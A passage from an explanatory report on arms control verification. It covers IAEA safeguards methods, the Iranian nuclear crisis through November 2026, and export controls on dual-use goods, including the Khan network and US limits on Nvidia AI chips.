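| Easy to tell apart, many uses | 16 | 16 | Airships, railcars and torpedoes, where victors imposed limits on defeated states |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | 6 | 3 | Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, where other factors made arms control unattractive |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | 5 | 1 | The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification |

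All 18 episodes with distinguishable technologies led to some kind of agreement, compared with four of the 11 with indistinguishable ones. The counts are much less informative about integration, or how many uses a technology has. Among the indistinguishable technologies, three of the six with few uses had agreements, as did one of the five with many uses. Reclassifying one or two technologies could erase that difference. The archives offer better evidence on integration, because they show negotiators discussing what inspections would give away.

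Some of the classifications are open to question. Chemical technology and biotechnology after 1953 have identical ratings. In both, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and integration is low in the military and high in the civilian economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology in the cell where inspections are possible and biotechnology in the dead zone. They justify the first choice by saying that chemical weapons have a narrow military role, but so do germ weapons. If both technologies were in the same cell, one of the two treaties would count against the theory. So the theory doesn't explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors, unless something else distinguishes the two technologies, such as how easily a small stock of bacteria can grow.

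Aircraft are rated highly distinguishable for the whole period from 1903 to 2020. But British officials in 1921 complained of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation", and Coe and Vaynman give this as one reason the powers failed to limit air forces between the wars. The failure would fit the theory if aircraft had been in the dead zone at the time, which suggests that a single rating for the whole period is too coarse.

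Vaynman and Volpe count the absence of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support for their argument, although governments may have seen too little benefit in limiting them. They give this same reason for not counting technologies such as microprocessors.

### What nuclear inspectors do

Inspectors concentrate on nuclear material because work on the weapon itself is easier to hide. Coe and Vaynman add that looking for weapons work could mean inspecting many military bases, which would reveal much more about the country's defences. They say this is why the 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of its civilian nuclear plants but not its military bases.

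The basic method is accounting, much as in a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 2,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 450 kg, it should have 2,050 kg left. If inspectors measure 2,045 kg, they need to know whether measurement error could explain the 5 kg difference.

Inspectors check the operator's figures by measuring a random sample of containers. If someone has emptied ten of 100 drums, measuring 20 at random will find at least one of the empty ones about 90% of the time. If only one drum is empty, the chance is 20%. Small diversions are harder to find, but someone who relies on them has to make many to get enough material for a bomb.

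Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal can't stop anyone from opening a container, but if it is broken, someone may have opened it. If a seal is broken or a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure the contents again. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that inspectors' first goal on returning to Iran would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Worldwide, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

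Environmental samples can reveal undeclared work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. In 1992 such analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, though it had declared doing so only once. Samples reveal less about motive. In January 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment to 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the IAEA did not find that explanation inconsistent with its information.

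The Additional Protocol extends this work beyond declared material to address the gap that Iraq exploited before 1991. A country that accepts it must report on activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice for another building at a site they are already inspecting.

### What "no diversion" means

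An IAEA finding of no diversion covers only the material that a state has declared and that inspectors could check. If a state has the Additional Protocol and the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activities, it may eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) says that 75 states had the broader conclusion for 2025. The agency was still evaluating another 63 with the protocol in force.

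Governments sometimes treat a lack of evidence of diversion as confirmation that a nuclear programme is peaceful. Iran's atomic energy organisation made this argument about Iran's programme in June 2025. But the head of the IAEA told its board that the agency could not assure them the programme was "exclusively peaceful" until Iran helped to resolve the outstanding questions.

Even the IAEA's broader conclusion is not a judgement about what a state could do next. The United Arab Emirates, which has renounced enrichment, has now received it for four years running, according to Rasheed (2026), *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*. Japan, the usual example of latency, has received it for about two decades.

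### Politics, new sensors and AI

Vaynman and Volpe hold politics constant, so their theory describes how hard an agreement would be to verify if governments wanted one, which they may not. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, although missiles were no harder to identify than before. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes officials' fear that seeming too eager for arms control would invite demands for concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine. But political uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can also make adversaries more willing to agree, according to a later argument by Vaynman summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

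The theory also treats monitoring tools as fixed, although they keep improving. Better sensors can let an outsider detect more without inspections, as in the last row of the numerical example, or limit what inspectors see, as at the missile factory. Coe and Vaynman add that a neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But the inspected state would have to trust the inspectorate, and Iraq had reason not to trust its inspectors.

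Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because they think military AI systems will look like civilian ones, and inspecting their inner workings could expose secrets about many other weapons and products. Both points are plausible, but their data don't test them. AI is not among the 24 technologies, and they describe it as an enabling technology, a type their rules exclude. They also treat AI as one thing, although a large data centre and a copied file of model weights pose very different detection problems. Whether monitoring AI chips could work is a separate technical question.

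For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* similarly predicts that future negotiators will concentrate on weapons they can monitor and behaviour states should avoid. A rule against attacking satellites, for example, doesn't require anyone to decide whether a repair craft is a weapon. But governments can respond only after someone has broken the rule. That delay is more tolerable when the first violation destroys one satellite than when it releases a contagious disease.

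## What happened when Iran's capability was attacked?

Governments sometimes try to destroy a capability whose purpose they cannot establish. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, when inspectors were still visiting them, and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Before the first attack, outsiders knew a great deal about Iran's capability but disagreed about what Iran had decided to do with it, and they now know much less about both.

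### The 2015 nuclear deal

Iran agreed the deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for relief from sanctions, it accepted the caps meant to keep its breakout time at a year or more. The cap on centrifuges was to last ten years, and the caps on the uranium stock and its enrichment level (3.67%) were to last fifteen. Iran also sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, stopped enriching at Fordow and filled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete.

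The caps did not depend on trusting Iran. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some of the work had continued until 2009. Iran denied this. In the deal it pledged never to seek nuclear weapons and accepted bans on specific activities, such as computer simulation of nuclear explosions. Even if the pledge was false, the caps would have kept Iran about a year from having the material for a bomb, at least until they began to expire.

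President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. He objected to the expiry dates, among other things, and cited documents that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse, which described plans from before the end of 2003 for several warheads. The plans are strong evidence of what Iran wanted then, and the fact that Iran kept them suggests that it wanted to preserve the knowledge, but they don't show that it was building anything in 2018.

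### From 3.67% to 60%

Iran stayed within the caps for about a year after the American withdrawal, then broke them one at a time. It exceeded the limits on its enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019 and began enriching to 20% in January 2021. It reached 60% that April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant, which it blamed on Israel.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made its centrifuges. This attracted less attention than Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60%, but the IAEA has been unable to count new centrifuges since then, so even before the bombing inspectors could not rule out a hidden store of them.

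The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its board, estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The stock had been 274.8 kg in February, so it was growing by about 42 kg a month, or roughly one bomb's worth. Iran also had 6,024 kg enriched to up to 5%. If all of it was close to 5%, it could have supplied about eleven more bombs, though only after far more enrichment work.

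Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have accumulated uranium enriched to 60%. ECFR's *A guide to uranium enrichment* describes this level as far above what any civilian use would justify. Iranian leaders denied intending to build weapons and said they had accelerated the programme in response to sanctions and the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal. The stock would have been useful to a government that wanted a bomb, one that wanted to keep the option, or one that wanted something to trade for an end to sanctions.

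### Was Iran building a bomb in 2025?

American intelligence agencies assessed in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear bomb, according to *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb* (Tollast, 2025). They added that pressure had probably built on the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to restart the weapons programme he had suspended in 2003. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons in public after decades of taboo. According to Jewish Insider, she thought this had probably emboldened those in the government who wanted a bomb.

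In 2024, the agencies said that Iran's activities put it in a better position to make a nuclear device "if it chooses to do so". A brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) contrasted this wording with their later assessment that Khamenei had not decided to make one. The two assessments are compatible, since Iran's capability could grow without a decision to build a device.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had linked to a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s, and Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully with the investigation. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, but it did find that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan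 the same day, and inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June.

Israel started bombing Iran on 13 June. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a few days later that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Israel may have known about small experiments that inspectors couldn't see, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check.

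### The loss of inspections

American aircraft and missiles hit three nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and the Israeli campaign lasted until 24 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. It later judged that the attacks had affected seven plants containing declared nuclear material, and confirmed that thirteen other declared facilities were unaffected.

Inspectors depend on what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits showing that the material they last measured is still in place. Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is easy to lose track of because one lorry could carry the whole stock. It would weigh about 650 kg, including the fluorine combined with the uranium but not the containers.

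On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which replied that no member can suspend its safeguards agreement. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, met in Cairo on 9 September and agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared plants and material. Later that month Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended. Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites, as Grossi told the board in November (IAEA, 2025). But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an agency report that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

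In February 2026, satellite photographs showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its 60% uranium. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused, saying that military attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards impracticable. The photographs could not show whether the vehicles were removing uranium, repairing the tunnels or blocking the entrances against another attack.

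### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks, as TIME (2026) reported.

Gabbard's testimony that month did not support him. In her written statement, she wrote that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme, that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, and that cement blocked the entrances to the bombed underground plants. According to Global News, she instead told the senators that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage. She said she had left out the written passage because time was running short.

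Under questioning, Gabbard said that Iran still intended to rebuild and expand enrichment, according to California Insider's *Iran Regime ‘Intact but Largely Degraded,’ Intelligence Director Gabbard Says*. At the same hearing, CIA director John Ratcliffe made the broader claim that he saw no evidence Iran had abandoned its nuclear ambitions. Neither statement shows that Iran had decided to make a bomb, and Ratcliffe's is the weaker evidence because it reports only a lack of evidence that Iran had changed course.

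The new attacks damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy-water plant. They also forced the IAEA to stop its remaining inspections, though its staff visited the Bushehr power station in early June. That month Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end the war, leaving the nuclear programme to later talks. According to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), the two governments gave conflicting accounts of whether inspectors would get access. Grossi noted that Iran had declared it did not intend to build weapons, but said "intentions are not enough".

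### The referral and the position now

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the referral rested on the June 2025 finding about the old uranium traces. That finding predated the dispute over the bombed sites, though the resolution also mentioned the board's June 2026 demand that Iran declare its remaining stocks.

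The previous referral, in 2006, led to sanctions. This one probably won't, because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any Security Council action. The earlier sanctions had also returned in 2025, so there was less pressure left to add. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the resolution "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

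After the vote, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Araghchi and the American envoy communicated indirectly in New York on 21 September, without a breakthrough. In November Trump said he didn't need a deal to end the war. Talks on limiting Iran's nuclear activities had still not begun, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report. It also says inspectors, who had worked in Iran almost daily before June 2025, had made two visits in three months, both to Bushehr.

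In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted by Hürriyet Daily News. The agency can confirm neither that Iran has moved uranium to a weapons programme nor that it hasn't. The latest figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% is still 440.9 kg, as of the day the bombing began. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of this is at one site.

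The report also singled out the enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, where the agency thinks much of the uranium enriched to 60% is. If Iran could install working centrifuges there, it might be able to enrich that uranium further without moving it in view of satellites.

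At the IAEA board meeting of 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran has not changed its position since. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks.

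### How much time did the strikes gain?

American officials have given several estimates of Iran's timeline, but they measure different things. Officials speaking to CNN gave the mid-June 2025 estimate, and the latest comes from a Reuters report relayed by i24NEWS.

| When | Who estimated | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than a week | Time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb |
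| Mid-June 2025 | Intelligence agencies | Up to three years | Time to make a weapon and be able to deliver it |
| Late June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency, preliminary | A few months | Delay caused by the strikes |
| July 2025 | Pentagon | One to two years | Delay caused by the strikes |
| Summer 2025, repeated in spring 2026 | Intelligence agencies | Nine months to a year | Time to make a bomb |

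No estimate from before the strikes is directly comparable to the latest one. The closest is the Arms Control Association's, which was about a week for the material and up to six months for the warheads. If the latest estimate covers the same work, the strikes added at least three to six months to the time Iran would need. The 2026 attacks apparently added no time. i24NEWS attributes this to the American focus on leaders and conventional forces, and to the survival of the enriched uranium.

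These extra months are useful only if someone notices that Iran has started. Suppose that before the strikes a bomb would have taken 180 days and inspectors would have detected the first step within a week. Governments would have had 173 days to respond. If a bomb now takes 270 to 365 days, foreign intelligence would have to detect the first step within about 97 to 192 days to give them the same amount of time. Nobody has published evidence of how quickly it could. The one-week assumption is optimistic, since inspectors might have missed a secret weapons workshop even in 2025.

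The estimates also assume that Iran has decided to build a bomb. If it had not decided to by June 2025, the strikes added time to a project it had not started. Trump's claim of two weeks matches none of the published estimates for a finished weapon. It is closest to the estimate of less than a week to produce the material, but that estimate was for plants that were working in 2025 and were in ruins by 2026.

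### What does refusing inspectors reveal?

The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that a government with nothing to hide would let inspectors in, and that openness is the best protection against attack. But in 2025 Israel bombed Iranian plants that inspectors were visiting, which counts against this argument. An attacker could also use information about where the uranium survived to choose its next targets. Iran's deputy foreign minister has suggested that the United States wants inspections so it can learn how well its bombs worked.

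A government hiding a weapons programme would probably refuse inspections, but so might one that only feared another attack. Suppose 95% of governments hiding a programme would refuse, as would 80% of those that only feared an attack. If the estimated chance that Iran was hiding a programme was 10% beforehand, a refusal would raise it to only about 12%.

Fear of attack explains some of Iran's refusals less well. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, without visiting the site, but Iran did not arrange it. Drawings of an underground plant would also be useful to an attacker, but Iran could have met part of the request without revealing the plant's layout. Iran has also failed to give the agency the accounting report that its safeguards agreement requires.

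The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran reaffirmed in writing its commitment to resume full safeguards when conditions allow. Iran's foreign ministry said in November that the country would keep its NPT obligations as long as it remained a party to the treaty, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). That is reassuring for now, but the treaty lets a member withdraw on ninety days' notice.

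### The case for striking

The attacks stopped the growth of Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium, which had been increasing by about one bomb's worth a month. At that pace, Iran would have added enough for another 17 bombs by November 2026. The three enrichment plants known to have been operating in June 2025 are destroyed or badly damaged, and Iran has said it is no longer enriching. Israel also killed more than ten nuclear scientists, whose experience would have been useful in making a weapon.

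Waiting was also risky, because Iran was preparing another enrichment plant, probably underground, and each new underground site would have made a later attack harder. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argues that the destruction of Iran's air defences has reduced the nuclear danger by leaving the remaining plants exposed. If he is right, governments need less time to respond to a violation, which partly makes up for detecting it later. But an air force can't bomb uranium it hasn't located, so his argument applies better to the plants than to the uranium stock.

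One encouraging precedent is Israel's 2007 strike that destroyed a reactor Syria was secretly building. No evidence has emerged that Syria rebuilt it, but Syria had far less to rebuild with than Iran, which can make its own centrifuges.

### The case against

The strikes were much more effective against Iran's enrichment plants than against its uranium. They removed much of Iran's capacity to enrich more, but on the eve of the 2026 war the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the 60% stock was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. About 98% of the enrichment work on that material is already done, so a small hidden plant could finish it. Before June 2025, inspectors would very likely have noticed if Iran had taken the material, but the attacks removed the best means of knowing what happened to it.

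The attacks may also have made a bomb more attractive. Fuhrmann's theory of latent deterrence holds that the ability to build a weapon can protect a state if it shows restraint. Iran had that ability, and American intelligence thought it was not building a bomb, but it was attacked twice. Some Iranian leaders could conclude that only a finished weapon deters attack, and others that getting close to one provokes it. The killing of Khamenei removed the leader who had suspended the weapons programme.

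Iranian statements since the war do not settle whether Iran wants a weapon. Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, said in November 2026 that Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for propulsion. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, points out that this was not an official decision and that there is no verified evidence of movement towards a bomb since inspections stopped. Araghchi has called giving up the enriched uranium a red line, which could mean that Iran wants a weapon or that it refuses to surrender its main bargaining chip during a war.

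Iraq is the usual warning against such attacks. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more people and money into a secret nuclear effort, including the enrichment programme that inspectors found ten years later. Historians disagree about how much of this the attack caused, because Iraq was already interested in weapons. Eslami now says that Iran built its underground sites because of threats from Israel and the United States. Other governments that accept inspections of their enrichment plants may also now doubt that doing so protects the plants. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports that Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, complained to the board that its members had condemned Israel's attack in 1981 but not the larger attacks on Iran.

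### What evidence would decide between them?

An inventory of Iran's uranium would be the most useful evidence. If inspectors found nearly all 440.9 kg still in its containers, Iran would not have diverted much, and the loss of knowledge would have done less harm than critics feared. If much of it was missing, inspectors would have to work out whether bombs had scattered it or someone had taken it. They would also need the production records for centrifuges made since February 2021, because the uranium is far more dangerous if Iran has machines to enrich it.

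Evidence of Iran's intent would help in judging the strikes only if it could be dated. An order to build a bomb issued before 13 June 2025, or proof that the strikes interrupted work on a warhead, would greatly strengthen the case for the strikes. An order issued afterward would support the argument that the strikes gave Iran a stronger motive to build one. Such evidence usually comes from documents or defectors, as it did in Iraq, and may take years to appear.

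The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the attacks. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June 2025, two days after Israel started bombing, and the war of 2026 began two days after talks in Geneva. Records of what each side was ready to accept could show whether Iran might have exported the uranium or diluted it under inspection. If Iran still has no bomb in five years, outsiders won't be able to tell from that alone whether the strikes prevented one or Iran had never decided to build it.

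## How are components with ordinary uses controlled?

Iran began its enrichment programme with designs and parts it bought secretly abroad in the 1980s and 1990s. Export controls are meant to stop such purchases before a plant is built. Governments require a licence for certain exports and decide case by case whether to grant it. Control lists identify some of the goods that need a licence by name and technical properties. Catch-all controls extend the requirement to unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or is told, that they are intended for a forbidden end use.

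### Lists of goods

Governments negotiate most control lists in informal groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members, keeps two lists. One covers goods made specifically for nuclear use, such as complete centrifuges, which members supply only under IAEA safeguards. The other covers dual-use goods that a nuclear programme needs, including certain metals, vacuum pumps and electrical equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, has a much longer list of electronics, computers, sensors and other goods useful for conventional weapons.

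The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list includes aluminium tubes if they are more than 75 mm across and the alloy can withstand 460 megapascals of tension. The tubes Iraq bought before the 2003 war were 81 mm across and strong enough, so they were on the list. Anyone could have established that by measuring the tubes and checking the manufacturer's certificate, but this would not have shown whether the tubes were for centrifuges or rockets.

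A list makes clear to exporters which goods are controlled, but buyers can order goods that fall just outside its limits, and manufacturers can design goods to do so. Lists are also slow to change. Both groups decide by consensus and Russia belongs to both, so the United States and several allies have introduced some new controls nationally since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Catch-all controls

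The American catch-all rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They forbid exporting an item without a license if the exporter knows it is for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or certain other end uses. BIS defines "knowledge" to include both positive knowledge and awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when an exporter deliberately avoided finding out.

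BIS publishes examples of "red flags" that should make an exporter suspicious. For example, the customer may be reluctant to explain the end use, refuse routine installation and training, or give a freight company's address as the final destination. If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says. If there is one, the exporter has to resolve it, drop the sale or apply for a licence.

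The Bureau of Industry and Security can also send an exporter an "is informed" letter saying that a particular sale needs a licence, without having to show that the exporter knew anything. If the shipment is already on its way, it must stop until the exporter has the licence. These letters let officials act on secret intelligence about a buyer without revealing it.

Article 4 of the European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) leaves more of the decision to officials than American rules do. An exporter needs authorisation for unlisted goods if its national authority has told it that they "are or may be intended" for use in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The same applies to military uses in countries under an arms embargo and to parts for illegally exported arms. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation.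 Suspicion alone creates a duty only where a member state has legislated for it. An American exporter with good reason to know about a weapons use can therefore break the law in circumstances where a European one might not.

### A fictional order

Suppose a trading company in a Gulf port asks an aluminium mill in Ohio for 6,000 high-strength tubes, 70 mm across, and says they are for bicycle frames. The mill first checks the export control list. The alloy is strong enough to be covered, but the tubes are 5 mm too narrow. The mill then confirms that the destination is not under embargo and that the trader is not on the government's list of restricted buyers. So far the mill needs no licence.

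Suppose a trader orders tubes from a mill and says they are for bicycle frames. A sales engineer at the mill notices that the order specifies wall thickness to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, which bicycle frames don't need. The trader's website sells bathroom tiles, and the delivery address belongs to a freight company. These are red flags, so the mill asks who will use the tubes. If the trader named a real bicycle factory and the factory gave a good reason for the specification, the mill could ship the tubes.

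Instead, the trader names an engineering institute in another country, which the mill discovers is linked to an enrichment plant outside IAEA safeguards. The mill now has knowledge in the legal sense and applies for a licence. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Energy's engineers think the tubes could be rotors for a small centrifuge, and an intelligence report shows that the institute has also been looking for vacuum pumps. The officials refuse the licence, and BIS sends "is informed" letters to other mills so that the trader can't buy the tubes from them instead.

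A more careful buyer could have ordered the tubes to looser tolerances, finished them in its own workshop and invented a plausible bicycle factory. The mill would then probably have shipped them legally, because the catch-all control depended on the engineer noticing something odd.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistani agents began buying parts from European companies. In 1978 they ordered frequency changers, which control a centrifuge's speed, from a British subsidiary of Emerson Electric, supposedly for a textile mill. Britain's export control list did not include frequency changers, so the first batch left legally. When Britain added them to the list later that year, the agents tried to buy the parts to make their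 own.

By the late 1990s Khan was selling as well as buying. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges from his network, which divided the work among companies in Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and elsewhere. SCOPE, a Malaysian company, made thousands of aluminium parts from drawings. Many of them could pass for parts of ordinary machinery. SCOPE said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police accepted this.

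In October 2003, German and Italian authorities acting on American and British intelligence diverted a ship called the *BBC China* to an Italian port and found five containers of the Malaysian parts. They missed another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship, which Libya later reported. Spies who had penetrated the network exposed it, while licensing officials reviewing individual sales had not uncovered its work for Libya.

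Reviewing each sale separately fails when a buyer spreads orders across several companies, because no seller sees enough of the pattern. Suppose that one in 1,000 buyers is working for a secret centrifuge programme, which needs tubes, pumps, frequency changers, magnets and valves, and that such a buyer is five times as likely as an ordinary buyer to order each of these. A company that receives one of the orders should put the chance that its customer works for the programme at about 0.5%, which is too low to justify refusing the sale. Someone who could see that all five orders came from the same buyer would multiply the odds by five for each order, raising the chance to about 76%.

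That figure assumes that the orders are independent, but a company that makes industrial furnaces may also need pumps and valves together. The analyst also has to discover that several front companies are buying for the same customer. (Sellers of synthetic DNA have a similar problem when a customer splits an order between them.)

Governments and companies already pool some of this information. Suppliers Group members tell one another when they refuse a dual-use sale and agree to consult before approving a similar one. After Khan's exposure, the IAEA set up a unit to analyse covert nuclear trade, and companies can voluntarily report suspicious enquiries to it. These reports are useful because an enquiry a company turns down leaves no customs record. But companies may not want to reveal their customers, and a network that uses workshops in countries with weak controls may never approach a company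 that reports.

### Performance limits for AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800. Processing performance was calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

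Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia reduced the data rate to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the resulting chip in China as the A800. It made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed condition and added a limit on performance per square millimetre, to stop buyers getting round the rule by combining many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing performance of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed a licence. The H20 also had fast memory, which made it better suited to inference than its score suggested. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, using its power to inform exporters individually. That summer it reversed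 course, and according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chip sales in China.

Chip factories have had the same difficulty as SCOPE. In 2024 researchers found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had reportedly made the chip for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei. BIS has since required factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The presumption makes disguise harder, but it also burdens honest small designers.

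### Sales of the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the 2022 performance measure, nearly seven times the H20's score. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had applied a presumption of denial to such licence applications, but would now review them case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 on the same measure and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

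The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer because of the sale, and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. These conditions do more to protect American supply and verify the hardware than to establish how the buyer will use it.

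China's government was as much of an obstacle as the American conditions. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, but about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue.

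### Renting chips instead of buying them

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies and limits for most other countries. It also covered the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it until November 2026.

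One result was confusion over whether sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that they did, as they had since November 2023. It is unclear how many chips the subsidiaries bought in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

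Cloud services left a wider gap in export controls. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips and rent them over the internet to a company in China without any chip entering China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

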